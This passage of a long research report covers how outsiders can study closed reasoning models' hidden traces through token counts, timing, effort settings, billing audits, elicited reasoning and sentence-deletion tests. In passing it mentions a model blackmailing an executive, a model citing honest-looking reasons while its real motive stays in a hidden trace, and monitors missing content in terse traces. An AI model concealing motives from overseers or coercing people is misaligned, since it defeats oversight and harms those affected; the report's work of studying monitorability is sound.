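A newer rule also prevents a rough version of the experiment with the professor's suggestion. In principle, a researcher could keep a whole encrypted block, delete the suggestion from the earlier question, and see whether the model still favored the professor's answer on the next turn. Where the rule applies, Anthropic checks whether the instructions, tools or messages before the block have changed. If they have, the request fails or the model continues without the block. Anthropic first applied this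 stricter rule to new accounts, and it now covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Outside researchers can still test whether a model's earlier reasoning, taken as a whole, affects what it does next. Anthropic allows programmers to remove reasoning blocks from a conversation's history, as long as they remove every block before a certain point, so a researcher can run the next turn with and without the earlier reasoning and compare the answers. This comparison can't show which sentence of the reasoning matters, and it can't test the trace behind an answer the model has already given.

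### Is the trace legible?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a simple test of legibility. A language model gives each trace two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and one for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The researchers used only hard tasks that the model being tested had solved.

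Emmons and colleagues scored five models' reasoning for legibility and coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% of the maximum for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, while Qwen3 235B, the lowest of the five, scored 97.3% and 95.3%. The researchers wanted to judge the models' reasoning, so they used internal traces rather than the summaries that users see. This limited them to two of Google's own models and three open-weight ones, so the study has no results for Claude or OpenAI's hosted models.

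If an outsider applied the same test to summaries, the legibility score would reflect the summarizer's writing. The coverage score would also be hard to interpret. When Emmons and colleagues removed reasoning steps from good traces to check their method, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. A fluent summary with missing steps would probably score similarly, and the outsider couldn't tell whether the model or the summarizer had skipped them. The test also lowers a trace's score for switching languages, as R1 sometimes did, but a summary written entirely in English would hide the switch.

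*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines legibility differently, as whether a weaker model can use the trace. The researchers gave weaker models longer and longer opening portions of a trace and measured how much their accuracy improved. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly. This is compatible with the high scores in the Google study, because a person may follow a trace that is too roundabout to help a weaker model. Running the test on a closed model's summaries would measure how much the summarizer's rewriting helps.

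The Google study is also more than a year old. Panfilov and colleagues have since found broken English in GPT traces. Current closed models may therefore score lower on the test, but outsiders have no traces to run it on.

### What behavior alone can show

Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's answers if they design an experiment well. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 without seeing a raw trace. He drew new versions of 25 visual illusions, such as two equal lines that seem to differ in length because of the fins at their ends. He asked about each image in several ways and repeated every prompt 16 times.

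His data show accuracy, consistency and the effect of changing the prompt. When two items really differed by 10%, Sonnet with reasoning on chose the correct one in essentially every trial. Sonnet gave the illusory answer in 0.6% of trials when he asked for the physical fact about an illusion, and in 87% when he stated the truth and then asked how the picture looked.

Watanabe also learned about how the models reached their answers by removing the features that cause each illusion and asking the same questions. The models still called an untwisted version of the Fraser spiral a spiral in at least 94% of trials, which suggests that they recognized a famous figure and gave the usual answer. A researcher with raw traces might have noticed this sooner, but the models' responses to the altered image are stronger evidence than a remark in a trace.

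Watanabe's experiment could not determine whether the remaining illusory answers came from something like human perception or from learning how people describe these figures. In a preliminary check, the reasoning summaries named the illusion and its "typical" answer before the model replied. Without the traces, he couldn't measure how often the models identified the illusion in this way, for the same reason that r is unknown in the equation above. Even with the traces, he would have needed another experiment to show that naming the illusion changed the answer.

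In hiring, an outsider can detect discrimination by sending a closed model the same résumé under different names and comparing how often it recommends an interview. Finding out how the bias enters the decision is harder. Macar and colleagues studied this with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, using names associated with Black women and white men. On average across eight résumés, differences in the traces' descriptions of the candidates statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight.

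Restarting the model after each sentence also showed which judgments affected the decision. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. An outsider testing a closed model could prove that the candidate's name affected the decision, but could not find out which of these judgments the name had changed.

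## What can token counts, response times and effort settings reveal?

Outsiders who can't read a closed model's reasoning can still measure and, to some extent, control how much it reasons. The developer reports a reasoning-token count, the user can time the response, and many services offer an effort setting. All three remain available when the summary is empty.

### Counting the hidden tokens

In a usage record like the Anthropic sample described earlier, subtracting the reasoning tokens from the output total gives the length of the visible answer. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, subtracting the visible tokens from the reported total to estimate the length of GPT-5.4 mini's traces. In tests of several OpenAI models, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by more than ten to one.

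Researchers can use these counts to test whether a model uses more reasoning tokens on harder problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) did this with problems that, in theory, require more written work as they get longer, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and its token count rose in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the count was far lower and often leveled off.

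One would expect that pattern if GPT-5.2 worked through the longer lists item by item. But any method whose work grows in proportion to the list would produce the same counts, so the counts can rule out some explanations without identifying the right one. Similarly, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found that the token counts of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 grew at similar rates as a puzzle got larger, but this doesn't show that the two models solved it in the same way.

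On very hard problems, token counts can fall as difficulty rises. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 34,900 output tokens at the easiest level and 51,200 at the next, then 40,900 and 26,900 at the two hardest. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts shrank from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models abandon a line of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. A count of 30,000 tokens from GPT-5.4 Pro could therefore come from an easy problem or from a very hard one it gave up on.

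Token counts are an even weaker guide to the quality of the reasoning. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 had the best accuracy at every difficulty and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model, used the most and was no more accurate. The paper's measure of efficient reasoning had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05).

### Does longer reasoning go with wrong answers?

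Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They ran o3-mini at medium and high effort, and used another model to grade the answers. They then estimated how the chance of a right answer changed with the number of reasoning tokens:

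log(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = a + b × tokens + effect of difficulty tier + effect of subject

The last two terms adjust for differences in problem difficulty. Even so, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

These figures don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or that a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong. They adjusted for difficulty using the dataset's ratings, but two problems with the same rating may not be equally hard for o3-mini.

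The three slopes are also hard to compare. o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium, even on problems it could already solve at medium. If every count doubled and no answer changed, the slope of 1.96 would fall to 0.98, which accounts for most of the difference between medium and high. The comparison between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort is more informative. Their token counts for correct answers were almost identical, yet o3-mini solved more problems, so the counts don't measure whatever improved.

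A better test is to compare attempts at the same question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this for the open-weight models Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and found that accuracy rose with trace length up to a point, then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models and found that the effect of length depended on the question's difficulty. An outsider can run the same comparison on a closed model by asking one question 100 times and recording each answer and its token count. This rules out differences between questions as an explanation, but a run may still be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to recover.

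Length can still be a useful warning sign, whatever causes it. A customer who knows that a model usually uses 3,000 tokens on a certain kind of question might have someone check an answer that took 20,000. The customer would first need to confirm that unusually long reasoning goes with more errors for that model and task, because in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), right and wrong answers to the same type of task had similar token counts.

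### Does a prompt change the amount of work?

Token counts can also show whether different instructions make a model reason more. In Raina and colleagues' study of human rights cases, GPT-5.4's average count was about twice as high with the method drawn from the court's guide as with the basic prompt. But they also ran the guide method at a higher effort setting, so the prompt may not have caused the doubling.

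The expert's method raised the average by only about 300 tokens, apparently at the same effort setting as the basic prompt. Counts for individual cases typically differed from the average by about 600 tokens, so some of that increase could be chance. The added reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 better at predicting the court's decisions. Its accuracy was 82% with the basic prompt and 77% with either method, a difference of one case. Always guessing "violation" would also have scored 77%.

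### What can a delay show?

Timing is most useful where the user doesn't receive a token count, as in many consumer apps. Suppose a model takes 30 seconds before its answer appears, and it normally writes 60 to 120 tokens a second. If it was reasoning the whole time, the length of the trace is:

30 × 60 = 1,800 tokens, or 30 × 120 = 3,600 tokens

The user can estimate the model's speed from how fast the visible answer arrives, but can't see what happened during the delay before it. Suppose a 30-second delay included 10 seconds in a queue, 12 seconds for a web search during which the model wrote nothing, and 2 seconds waiting for a summarizer. That leaves 6 seconds of reasoning, or 360 to 720 tokens at 60 to 120 tokens per second. An estimate based on the full 30 seconds would be five times too high.

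The speed can also change. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and each response may slow down when the service is busy. At 30 tokens a second, the original 30 seconds would produce only 900 tokens. Response time can also lead to an underestimate, since some systems run several lines of reasoning in parallel and so generate more tokens than one stream could.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by alternating two prompts many times over a day. Queues and server load should then affect both prompts about equally, so a consistent difference in delay probably comes from the prompts. The difference might still come from tool calls instead of reasoning.

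In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, found that o3's faster responses were more likely to be right. However, missing responses can mislead anyone who studies timing. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles in one set, and 82% of those were right, while at medium effort it scored 53% on the full set. The unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that the models also failed at lower effort, so a researcher who analyzed only the returned answers would have greatly overestimated the model.

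### Changing the effort setting

Token counts and delays leave the amount of reasoning up to the model, which may reason more because a question is hard. With an effort setting, the researcher can change the amount independently of the question. The researcher assigns questions to low or high effort at random, or runs every question several times at both levels in mixed order, and then calculates:

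effect of higher effort = average result at high effort − average result at low effort

Both groups contain equally hard questions, apart from chance, so the difference between them estimates the effect of the setting. Ballon and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more errors within each setting, but o3-mini still solved about 4 percentage points more problems at high effort than at medium. These results are compatible because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, even if additional reasoning helps.

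In this comparison, Ballon and colleagues capped responses at 25,000 tokens for medium effort and 100,000 for high, so the higher cap, rather than the greater effort, may have produced some of the gain.

The effect of more effort varies greatly between tasks and models:

- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort went from 25 to 100, for about 2.5 times the output tokens, according to *Exstill* (2026).
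- On a set of mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. Claude models solved between 2 and 6 whatever the setting.
- On a test of what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, o3's accuracy fell at higher effort, according to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026).

The maze result is strong evidence that reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at mazes, but it doesn't show what the reasoning contained. The model might have followed the corridors in the picture, or converted the picture into a grid of symbols and searched it square by square. Either method would raise the score, but only the second would work just as well without visual planning. As the paper's subtitle says, high maze accuracy does not imply visual planning.

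A researcher cannot always convert the effect of an effort setting into a gain per 1,000 tokens, because the setting may also change how many tools a model uses or how long its answer is. Either change could affect the result.

### "Medium" means different things

Two models at the same effort setting may do very different amounts of reasoning. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-using AI agents that come into conflict with each other, measured this for ten models, five of which are in the table. A "call" is one request by the model to use a tool.

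| Model | Reasoning tokens per call at low, medium and high effort | Increase from low to high | Calls with no reasoning, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 236 / 449 / 446 | 1.89 times | 0.6% / 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 / 118 / 171 | 1.83 times | 1.0% / 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 / 58 / 94 | 3.39 times | 10.6% / 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 / 114 / 250 | 5.03 times | 72.7% / 53.0% |
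| Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 18 / 47 | 9.07 times | 95.3% / 76.3% |

At medium effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash used about 25 times as many reasoning tokens per call as Opus 5. Even at high effort, Opus 5 used fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash did at low effort. A study that compares these models "at medium effort" therefore doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant. Matching them by token count would come closer to doing so, though models from different companies divide text into tokens differently.

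Opus 5's average reasoning per call rose ninefold from low to high effort, mostly because it reasoned more often. It reasoned before 4.7% of its calls at low effort and 23.7% at high, about five times as many. When it did reason, it wrote about 109 tokens at low effort (5.1 ÷ 0.047) and 196 at high (46.5 ÷ 0.237), less than twice as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before almost every call at every setting, so its increase came from writing more each time.

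Models also use different numbers of reasoning tokens at their top effort settings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found that, on a test of ambiguous language, no model's average count fell as its effort setting rose. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged at most 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial, while GPT-5.2 averaged up to 7,611.

### Can outsiders trust the reported counts?

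All of these methods, except timing and comparing results at different effort settings, depend on a token count reported by the company that charges for the tokens. Users can count the words in a visible answer, but not in the hidden reasoning. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite a test of o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000.

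Response times offer a crude check on reported token counts. If a developer reports 30,000 reasoning tokens for a response that took 30 seconds, the model must have averaged 1,000 tokens a second. A customer who sees the visible answer arrive at 100 tokens a second would have reason to question the count. But the count could be honest if the model reasoned in parallel, and a dishonest developer could delay the answer to make an inflated count look plausible.

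Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed a more thorough audit that doesn't require the developer to publish its traces. It has two parts:

1. The developer divides the trace into blocks and converts each token and block into a "fingerprint", a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines the fingerprints into one short code and gives the code to an independent auditor. The developer can't later replace a fingerprint without the code changing. The auditor checks a random sample of fingerprints against it.
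2. The auditor tests whether the sampled tokens fit their blocks and whether the blocks fit the final answer. This is meant to catch a developer that adds meaningless text to a trace and charges for it.

On traces from DeepSeek-R1, the audit caught up to 94.7% of inflated cases on average when the developer had added three fake tokens for every real one. When the fake tokens made up only about 10%, it caught 40.1%. The part of the audit that compares a trace with the answer also wrongly rejected about 12% of honest samples, perhaps because real traces contain detours that have little to do with the answer. The auditor can check more blocks before reaching a verdict, but if the trace still fails, the developer has to show the user the original text to clear itself.

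Wang and colleagues, from the same University of Maryland group, tried to avoid the need for an audit of each trace. Their method, PALACE, trains a small model to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. The developer must still supply examples with full traces for training. With one version of the predictor, the results on traces from R1 and a model distilled from it were:

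| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Error in the total over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General | 87.3% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 5.6% |
| Medical | 59.1% | 13.6% |

An auditor that flagged every count more than a third away from the prediction would wrongly flag roughly four in ten honest mathematics bills. Predicted totals are more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A customer with thousands of coding requests could probably detect a 50% overcharge from the total, but not a 5% one.

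Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest developer could get around CoIn, PALACE and a statistical audit, and substantially inflate its token counts. All three audits rely on material that the developer controls, such as the fingerprints, the training examples or the counts themselves. Publishing the traces wouldn't fully solve this, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. The three papers simulate dishonest billing and don't present evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has inflated a bill.

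An accurate count could also be higher than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines how a developer could secretly make a model's visible answers longer, for example through hidden instructions. The user would pay for extra tokens that the model really did generate. The paper's audit compares answers to pairs of related requests and covers only visible text, but a developer could lengthen hidden traces the same way. A long trace may then reflect the developer's instructions rather than the difficulty of the question.

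Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence that the developer can't alter, from secure hardware, a mathematical proof that the computation took place, or a third party that repeats it. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and Zhang (2026) propose such a system, called TokenProv. The developer issues a signed receipt for each request. The receipt alone proves only who issued the count, so either secure hardware or a later proof connects it to the actual run of the model. With signed receipts, the system kept at least 94.4% of normal processing capacity and added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. This overhead is not much of an obstacle to issuing receipts, but the developer has to agree to adopt the system.

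Inflated token counts would harm research less than they would harm customers. If a developer overstated every count by 20%, a researcher would still find that hard problems take three times as many tokens as easy ones. Such a comparison fails only if the error differs between the things being compared. This can happen even when the developer is honest, because a newer generation of a model may divide the same text into more tokens than an older one.

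## Can open models or elicited reasoning stand in for the hidden trace?

Token counts and effort settings indicate how much a closed model reasons, but not what the reasoning contains. To get text they can read, researchers can study the traces of an open-weight model and assume that closed models behave the same way. They can also get the closed model to write visible working text and assume that this elicited reasoning resembles the hidden trace.

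### From open models to closed ones

Evidence that a behavior is possible carries over from open models to closed ones more easily than evidence of how often it happens. One open model that blackmails an executive shows that reasoning models can do so, but it provides little evidence of how often Claude or GPT would. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the share of responses that mentioned a hint only in the trace ranged from about 20% to 95% across open models. With a range that wide, the average for open models is a poor estimate for a closed one.

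Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, checked one finding on six closed and seven open-weight models. Each model answered 1,000 problems immediately, without reasoning, and then again with a filler text, the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any particular answer. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the filler.

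| Model | Weights | Multi-step arithmetic, without filler | Change with filler | Four-digit multiplication, change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 61.7% | +30.0 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 45.8% | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 51.0% | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 31.5% | +8.7 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 23.2% | +3.0 | −2.3 |
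| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 99.8% | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 34.5% | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 23.4% | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 18.9% | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 13.6% | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 12.4% | +0.2 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 11.9% | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 11.0% | −1.3 | −0.4 |

The two groups agree reasonably well on multiplication, where filler helped some models of each kind, but they differ on multi-step arithmetic. Someone who tested only the open models would have concluded that filler doesn't help with such problems, but it did help three Claude models and Gemini.

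The open models were mostly weaker at arithmetic to begin with, but that can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5, yet it lost 1.8 points while Sonnet gained 8.7. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the least reliable figure in the table, because Baherwani and colleagues couldn't insert the filler themselves for that model. They warn that this may have skewed which responses they counted.

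Filler may help both kinds of model for different reasons. The researchers told Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. Filler raised Opus's compliance on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, and Opus multiplied as accurately as before on the rest. Qwen's compliance rose from 0% to 98.8%, but its multiplication got much worse, so it had probably found a shortcut.

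Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, also compared open and closed models, using pictures of two overlapping shapes. Each model described which shape was in front. Zhang then cut the conclusion from the description, kept the rest, and swapped in a picture with the opposite arrangement. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, the swap moved the answers of seven open models by only 2 to 9 points, compared with up to 77 points when there was no written description. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, however, followed the new picture even when it contradicted their own text.

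This difference may come from private reasoning rather than closed weights. Claude and GPT reasoned privately before answering. Three other models that the study counts as closed ran with reasoning off, and they followed their text just as the open models did.

A similar problem affects *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which tested models by giving them misleading captions for pictures. Closed models made the same kinds of mistakes as open ones but were much harder to mislead. All five open reasoning models came from the same seven-billion-parameter base model, so size could account for some of the gap.

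Emmons and colleagues, who could read both kinds of trace, reported the closest agreement. They considered the differences in legibility and coverage between Gemini's internal traces and those of three open-weight models mostly negligible, at least on hard problems that the models solved. Outsiders could not have known beforehand that legibility and coverage would carry over but the effect of filler on arithmetic would not.

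### Getting a closed model to show its working

The obvious way to elicit reasoning is to turn off a model's hidden reasoning and ask it to write out its steps in the answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 80 competition mathematics problems, and it worked poorly. Sol solved 25.0% with no reasoning, 36.3% when asked for its steps, and 97.5% with hidden reasoning at high effort. The steps it wrote were mostly tidy explanations for a reader, and asking for exhaustive work did not raise the score.

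The researchers got much better results by using a standard API feature to give the model a separate place to write before it answered. They turned hidden reasoning off wherever they could. Astra doesn't allow this, so they used its lowest effort setting, and OpenAI reported no hidden reasoning on nearly all of the mathematics problems. The method failed on Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in line with the refusals described earlier, so the Claude results come from older models. The researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic what they had found.

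The elicited text might be a justification written after the fact, so Luo and colleagues first tried the method on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, whose ordinary traces they could read. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Model | No reasoning | Ordinary reasoning, high effort | Elicited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 30.5% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
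| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Elicited reasoning gave Sol and Opus about nine-tenths of the gain they got from hidden reasoning. It nearly matched hidden reasoning on a set of coding problems. It fell further short on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where Opus scored 24% without reasoning, 27% with elicited reasoning and 33% with hidden reasoning.

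### How closely did the texts match?

The researchers also compared the wording of the two open models' traces, using a standard measure of shared words on which identical texts score 1. Two ordinary DeepSeek traces for the same problem scored 0.61 on average, while an ordinary trace and an elicited one scored 0.54. The figures for GLM were 0.59 and 0.47.

These scores are hard to interpret because any two solutions to the same problem share many words. A stricter measure counts shared sequences of five words. On that measure, GLM's elicited and ordinary traces scored 0.008. In a separate test on 33 of the problems, Opus's elicited text and DeepSeek's ordinary traces scored 0.0095. By this measure, then, GLM's elicited text was no closer to its own ordinary traces than Opus's elicited text was to those of another company's model.

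Luo and colleagues also sorted the sentences of the traces by function, such as planning, calculating or checking. Both kinds of trace contained every function in broadly similar proportions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger share of DeepSeek's ordinary traces went to exploring alternatives and reconsidering the approach. An investigator relying on the elicited text would therefore miss some of what the model considered and rejected.

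The validation on open models also failed to carry over to closed models in one measurable way, the length of the elicited traces. On both open models, DeepSeek and GLM, elicited traces were typically about 1.4 times as long as ordinary ones, but on three of the four closed models they were shorter. Sol, for instance, averaged 5,526 tokens of hidden reasoning but 3,925 tokens of elicited output, even counting the final answer.

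The wording of the request also changed the text. A more demanding instruction raised Sol's elicited output from 1,940 tokens to 3,481 and its accuracy from 81.3% to 91.3%. The same instruction reduced Astra's visible output. Astra wrote 594 visible tokens and 1,386 hidden ones under that instruction, compared with 1,755 visible tokens and only about 14 hidden ones under the wording the researchers chose for it. Anyone who read only the visible text under the demanding instruction would have missed most of the reasoning, and only the reported token count would have revealed this.

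### Astra's short traces

Luo and colleagues used the elicited text to compare how the four closed models reason. They turned each mathematics trace into a tree that starts a new branch whenever the model returns to an earlier stage of the solution. The table gives medians for the trees and averages for the tokens.

| Model | Width of tree (branches at the widest stage) | Depth (stages reached) | Size (total nodes) | Elicited output, tokens | Hidden reasoning in ordinary use, tokens |
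|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 | 1,752 | 2,903 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 | 3,925 | 5,526 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 | 16,283 | 24,087 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 | 27,851 | 27,846 |

Astra got about as far into a solution as the other models, with much less branching. It used the same kinds of steps but wrote down fewer of them. In one problem, Opus took several lines of algebra to show that three unknowns add up to 3, while Astra went straight to the factored equation and the result.

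Astra's traces are well supported as the shortest, since the hidden token counts put the models in the same order. The finding that they are also the most direct rests on the elicited text alone. Sol was asked for rejected ideas as well as successful ones, which would tend to widen its tree. But the two Claude models had even wider trees without that instruction, so wording can't explain the whole difference. Astra's hidden traces could also contain more branching than its elicited ones, just as DeepSeek's ordinary traces contained more exploration than its elicited ones.

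Such short text can be hard for a weaker model to use. The researchers gave Astra's traces, without the final answers, to several other models and asked them to solve the same problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 of the 80 wrong, and in 15 of those cases the trace contained the right answer. One trace included the calculation of a probability as 24/60 = 2/5, but GPT-5.4 nano answered 2/3. A small model that monitors Astra might also overlook something explicit in the trace.

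### What equal accuracy can show

The accuracy results are good evidence that elicited text can serve much the same function as a hidden trace. Sol's score rose by 66 points, far more than with meaningless filler, so the content of the text almost certainly mattered.

But different texts can do the same work. The earlier example found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by repeated division. A model could also factor the two numbers:

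1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17

462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11

The shared factors are 3 and 7, so the answer is again 21. A model could use division in its hidden trace and factoring in its elicited text, and its accuracy would be the same either way. Similarly, the reconstructed traces described earlier helped student models whether or not they matched the originals.

How much this matters depends on the question.

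| Question | Is elicited reasoning enough? |
|---|---|
| Does written working help the model with this kind of task? | Yes, because a comparison of accuracy answers it |
| Is this written solution valid? | Yes, because a reader can check the steps regardless of where they came from |
| Which model reasons at greater length? | Usually, and hidden token counts provide a check |
| How often does the model abandon an approach? | Only as a rough guide, since elicited text may contain less exploration |
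| Why did the model give a particular answer last week? | No, because the elicited text comes from a new run |
| Is the model concealing a motive? | No |

Suppose a company uses a model to choose suppliers and suspects that the model favors one for a reason it doesn't disclose. The model might choose the same supplier with hidden and with elicited reasoning, and cite price and delivery time in the elicited text. That result is equally consistent with an honest model and with one that mentions the real reason only in its hidden trace.

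Open models often behave this way in their final answers, as the hint tests described earlier showed. Elicited reasoning may well be more candid than final answers, but Luo and colleagues' validation cannot show whether it is, because mathematics, science and coding problems gave the models no motive to conceal. A more relevant validation would run the hint test on open models and compare how often ordinary and elicited traces acknowledge the hint. A high rate in both would make elicited reasoning more useful for studying motives, though the result would still have to carry over to closed models.

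An elicited text that contains a bad motive would deserve investigation, but finding only good motives in it is weak evidence that the hidden trace also contains only good ones.

### Did the step-necessity study reach hidden reasoning?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, set out to measure whether models really use the steps they write. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on up to six kinds of task. The procedure was:

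1. Ask the model to work through a problem step by step, and split its response into sentences.
2. Delete one sentence, show the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again.
3. Show the model the question with just one of the sentences, and ask again.

Each sentence goes through both tests, which give two rates and a combined score:

necessity = sentences whose deletion changes the answer ÷ all sentences

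sufficiency = sentences that alone produce the original answer ÷ all sentences

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In labeling film reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, for a score of almost zero. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini genuinely reasons through its steps, while GPT-5.4's steps are decorative. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

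OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw traces, so the study must have deleted sentences from the response that o4-mini wrote for the user. The study also tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their traces are readable, but the study doesn't specify whether the deleted sentences came from the traces, the answers or both.

A low score therefore doesn't show that a closed model's hidden trace is decorative. When a sentence is removed from the reasoning, the model still has the question and may answer it from scratch. One of the study's examples is a review that reads "very, very slow", which GPT-5.4 hardly needs written reasoning to classify. Basu and Chakraborty argue that a necessity of 0.1% would require about a thousand independent lines of reasoning, but one is enough if the model can reread the review.

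The high score for o4-mini has a different problem. With only two possible labels, random guessing would reproduce the original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw the review and one of its own sentences, it reproduced its original answer 1.6% of the time. Shuffling the sentences, which removes nothing, changed its answer in 91% of trials. Real use of the steps seems unlikely to produce results so far from chance. More likely, many replies were empty or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program counted them as changed answers.

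Basu and Chakraborty had already run into one such error, when a program misread Claude Opus's answers on a news-sorting task and the model's necessity came out at 73%. After a correction, it was 3.5%. The raw responses, which they offer on request, would show whether something similar happened with o4-mini.

Their results for Kimi-K2.5 illustrate the limits of the argument from accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, Kimi got 2% right when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps. Yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't identify any sentence that the answer depended on.

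If the scoring is sound, the deletion test can still help a customer find out whether an answer depends on the explanation shown with it, but outsiders can't run the test on a hidden trace.

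## How much can excerpts and reports from people with access establish?

The real text of a closed model's hidden trace reaches the public only when someone with access publishes some of it or describes it. That usually happens in one of four ways:

- A developer shows off traces in which the model solves hard problems, as OpenAI did when it announced o1.
- A developer prints part of a trace in which something went wrong, usually in a system card.
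- A developer searches a large number of traces and reports how often it found some behavior.
- Outside evaluators read traces under an agreement with the developer and publish a report.

### One success and one failure

OpenAI published the o1 traces to illustrate the model's advance. In one, o1-preview is given a coded phrase with its solution and has to decode another message. It tries several ideas, then notices that each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them. For example, "oy", the 15th and 25th letters, becomes T, the 20th. Anyone can check this rule against the message. If OpenAI printed the trace unaltered, the trace shows that o1-preview could find a correct method by working through wrong ones.

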